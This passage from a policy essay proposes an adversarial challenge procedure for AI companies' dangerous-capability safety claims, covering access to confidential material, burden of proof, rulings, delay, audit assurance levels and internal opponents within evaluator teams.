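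Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use. The challenger could work through a temporary account on the company's computers, see only what the objection requires, and read sensitive documents on site. Brundage and colleagues add "clean teams", whose members see confidential material but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. A protective order, like those in the DNA software cases, could impose these limits on the challenger. Some risk remains, because every extra person with access could leak the material, and a leaked recipe for a weapon can do harm long after a court has punished the leaker. For the most dangerous subjects, the panel might allow only people with security clearance to do the test.

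A company could also withhold information until a challenger's deadline passes. After the September 11 attacks, an NRC licensing board extended a filing deadline because security information had become unavailable. An AI panel could similarly pause the deadline whenever the company withholds something the challenger needs. Brundage and colleagues want independent mediators to settle such disputes quickly. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. Post Office lawyers might have been less willing to resist handing over the Horizon error log if a judge could have assumed that it hurt their case.

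Few people are qualified to bring challenges, since this case needs people who understand the dangerous task, the statistics of trials, and how to get a model to perform at its best. But ten accepted objections a year would take only about seven person-years of testing. Conflicts of interest are a bigger difficulty, because the same experts may work for AI companies, invited evaluators or the panel itself. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods when people move between AI companies and auditors, which would reduce these conflicts but also leave fewer people available.

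### What the panel could rule

Before the ruling, both sides' experts would write down what they agree on, as experts did in *Castro* and the Horizon case. Here they might agree on the results and disagree only about how long a real attacker would practise, so the panel could concentrate on that question.

Suppose the challenger gives 150 novices a week of practice with the model, and 15 of the 150 people in the comparison group again succeed without it. The ruling would depend on how many succeed with it:

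| Successes with the model | Difference from the comparison group | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 150 | +2 points (−5 to +9) | The claim stands |
| 24 of 150 | +6 points (−2 to +14) | The company must narrow the claim |
| 45 of 150 | +20 points (+11 to +29) | The company must withdraw the claim |

In the middle case, neither side has proved its point. If the challenger had to prove the claim false, the claim would stand, much as fingerprint testimony stood in *Llera Plaza* because nobody had shown that the error rate was high. It seems fairer to make the company prove its claim, since the company chose the limit and could have run a larger trial. The company could still claim that the model gives little help in the first four hours. But that narrower claim would protect the public only if the company also stopped people from using the model on this subject for longer than that, so the company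 would need a new safeguard or a better trial.

The most serious objection to the procedure is delay. DeepMind expected its safety case to cover successor models for only about four months, and the procedure takes more than five in this example. The company could shorten the wait by filing its claim with the panel as soon as its trial ends, while it is still preparing the release. This would resemble the NRC's new approach of holding hearings while its staff are still working.

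The panel would also have to decide whether the model can stay on sale while a challenge is pending. To suspend a reactor licensing decision, an objector must show either harm that is "imminent, certain, and great" or that she is virtually certain to win. Hardly any AI challenger could meet that standard, because catastrophic misuse is never certain in advance. But stopping a release whenever someone objected would strongly encourage bad-faith filings. A reasonable compromise would be to keep the model available but block its help with the disputed subject until the panel rules.

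A late ruling can still be useful if it changes the next test. Abiri wants remedies to correct the rules as well as individual outcomes. If the panel finds that four hours of practice is too little, every developer making a similar claim should have to allow more time, even if the original model is no longer in use.

The panel will sometimes be wrong too. Its organisers could occasionally submit a mix of sound claims and claims with planted flaws to measure how often the procedure reaches the right answer.

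### Keeping invited evaluators and giving them an opponent

Employees may speak less freely to invited evaluators if they think an adversary will later read what they said. Companies might also have lawyers approve every document, or stop inviting evaluators. The rules could reduce these risks by giving the challenger the data behind the disputed claim but not the evaluator's interview notes or drafts. The challenger might miss something important in those notes, but if the employee had kept quiet, the evaluator would not have learned it either.

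The two systems can also work together. An invited evaluator can examine the whole company and find problems that an outsider wouldn't know to ask about. A challenger can then press one point until somebody answers, much as the subpostmasters' lawyers built on Second Sight's work.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance that an audit can provide. They call their cost estimates highly uncertain, and they set dates for the top two levels by assuming that large investments would begin soon.

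| Level | Length | Access | Cost | Expected to be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, plus some internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| 2, moderate | At least months | Some of the model's internals, safety documents and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | Everything relevant, including the model's weights | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
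| 4, very high | Continuous | Also unannounced inspections and several separately chosen teams | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

A level 1 auditor could notice that four hours was too short. A level 2 auditor, who repeats some of the company's own tests, might also discover that the company ran three trials and published the best one. Only the top two levels are meant to catch deliberate concealment. The challenger would have roughly level 2 access to one claim, for about the price of a level 2 audit that covers much more. Challenges are therefore an expensive way to check everything, and make more sense for claims that matter a lot and that somebody has a specific reason to doubt.

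A less demanding measure would be to require every invited evaluator to appoint an internal opponent, a team member assigned to argue that the team's conclusion is wrong. She would see the same evidence as her colleagues, ideally before hearing their views, and the evaluator would have to publish her objections with its report. In METR's pilot, such an opponent might have pursued the unflattering claims that METR left out.

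Giving one person this job may work better than asking the whole team to consider the other side, because it would use the partisanship that Murrie found in experts. Adding one person to a six-person team like Apollo's at OpenAI would increase its staff by about 17 percent. That person would still depend on the company for access and on the evaluator for employment, and so couldn't replace an outside challenger. But companies could accept this arrangement without waiting for a law or a panel.
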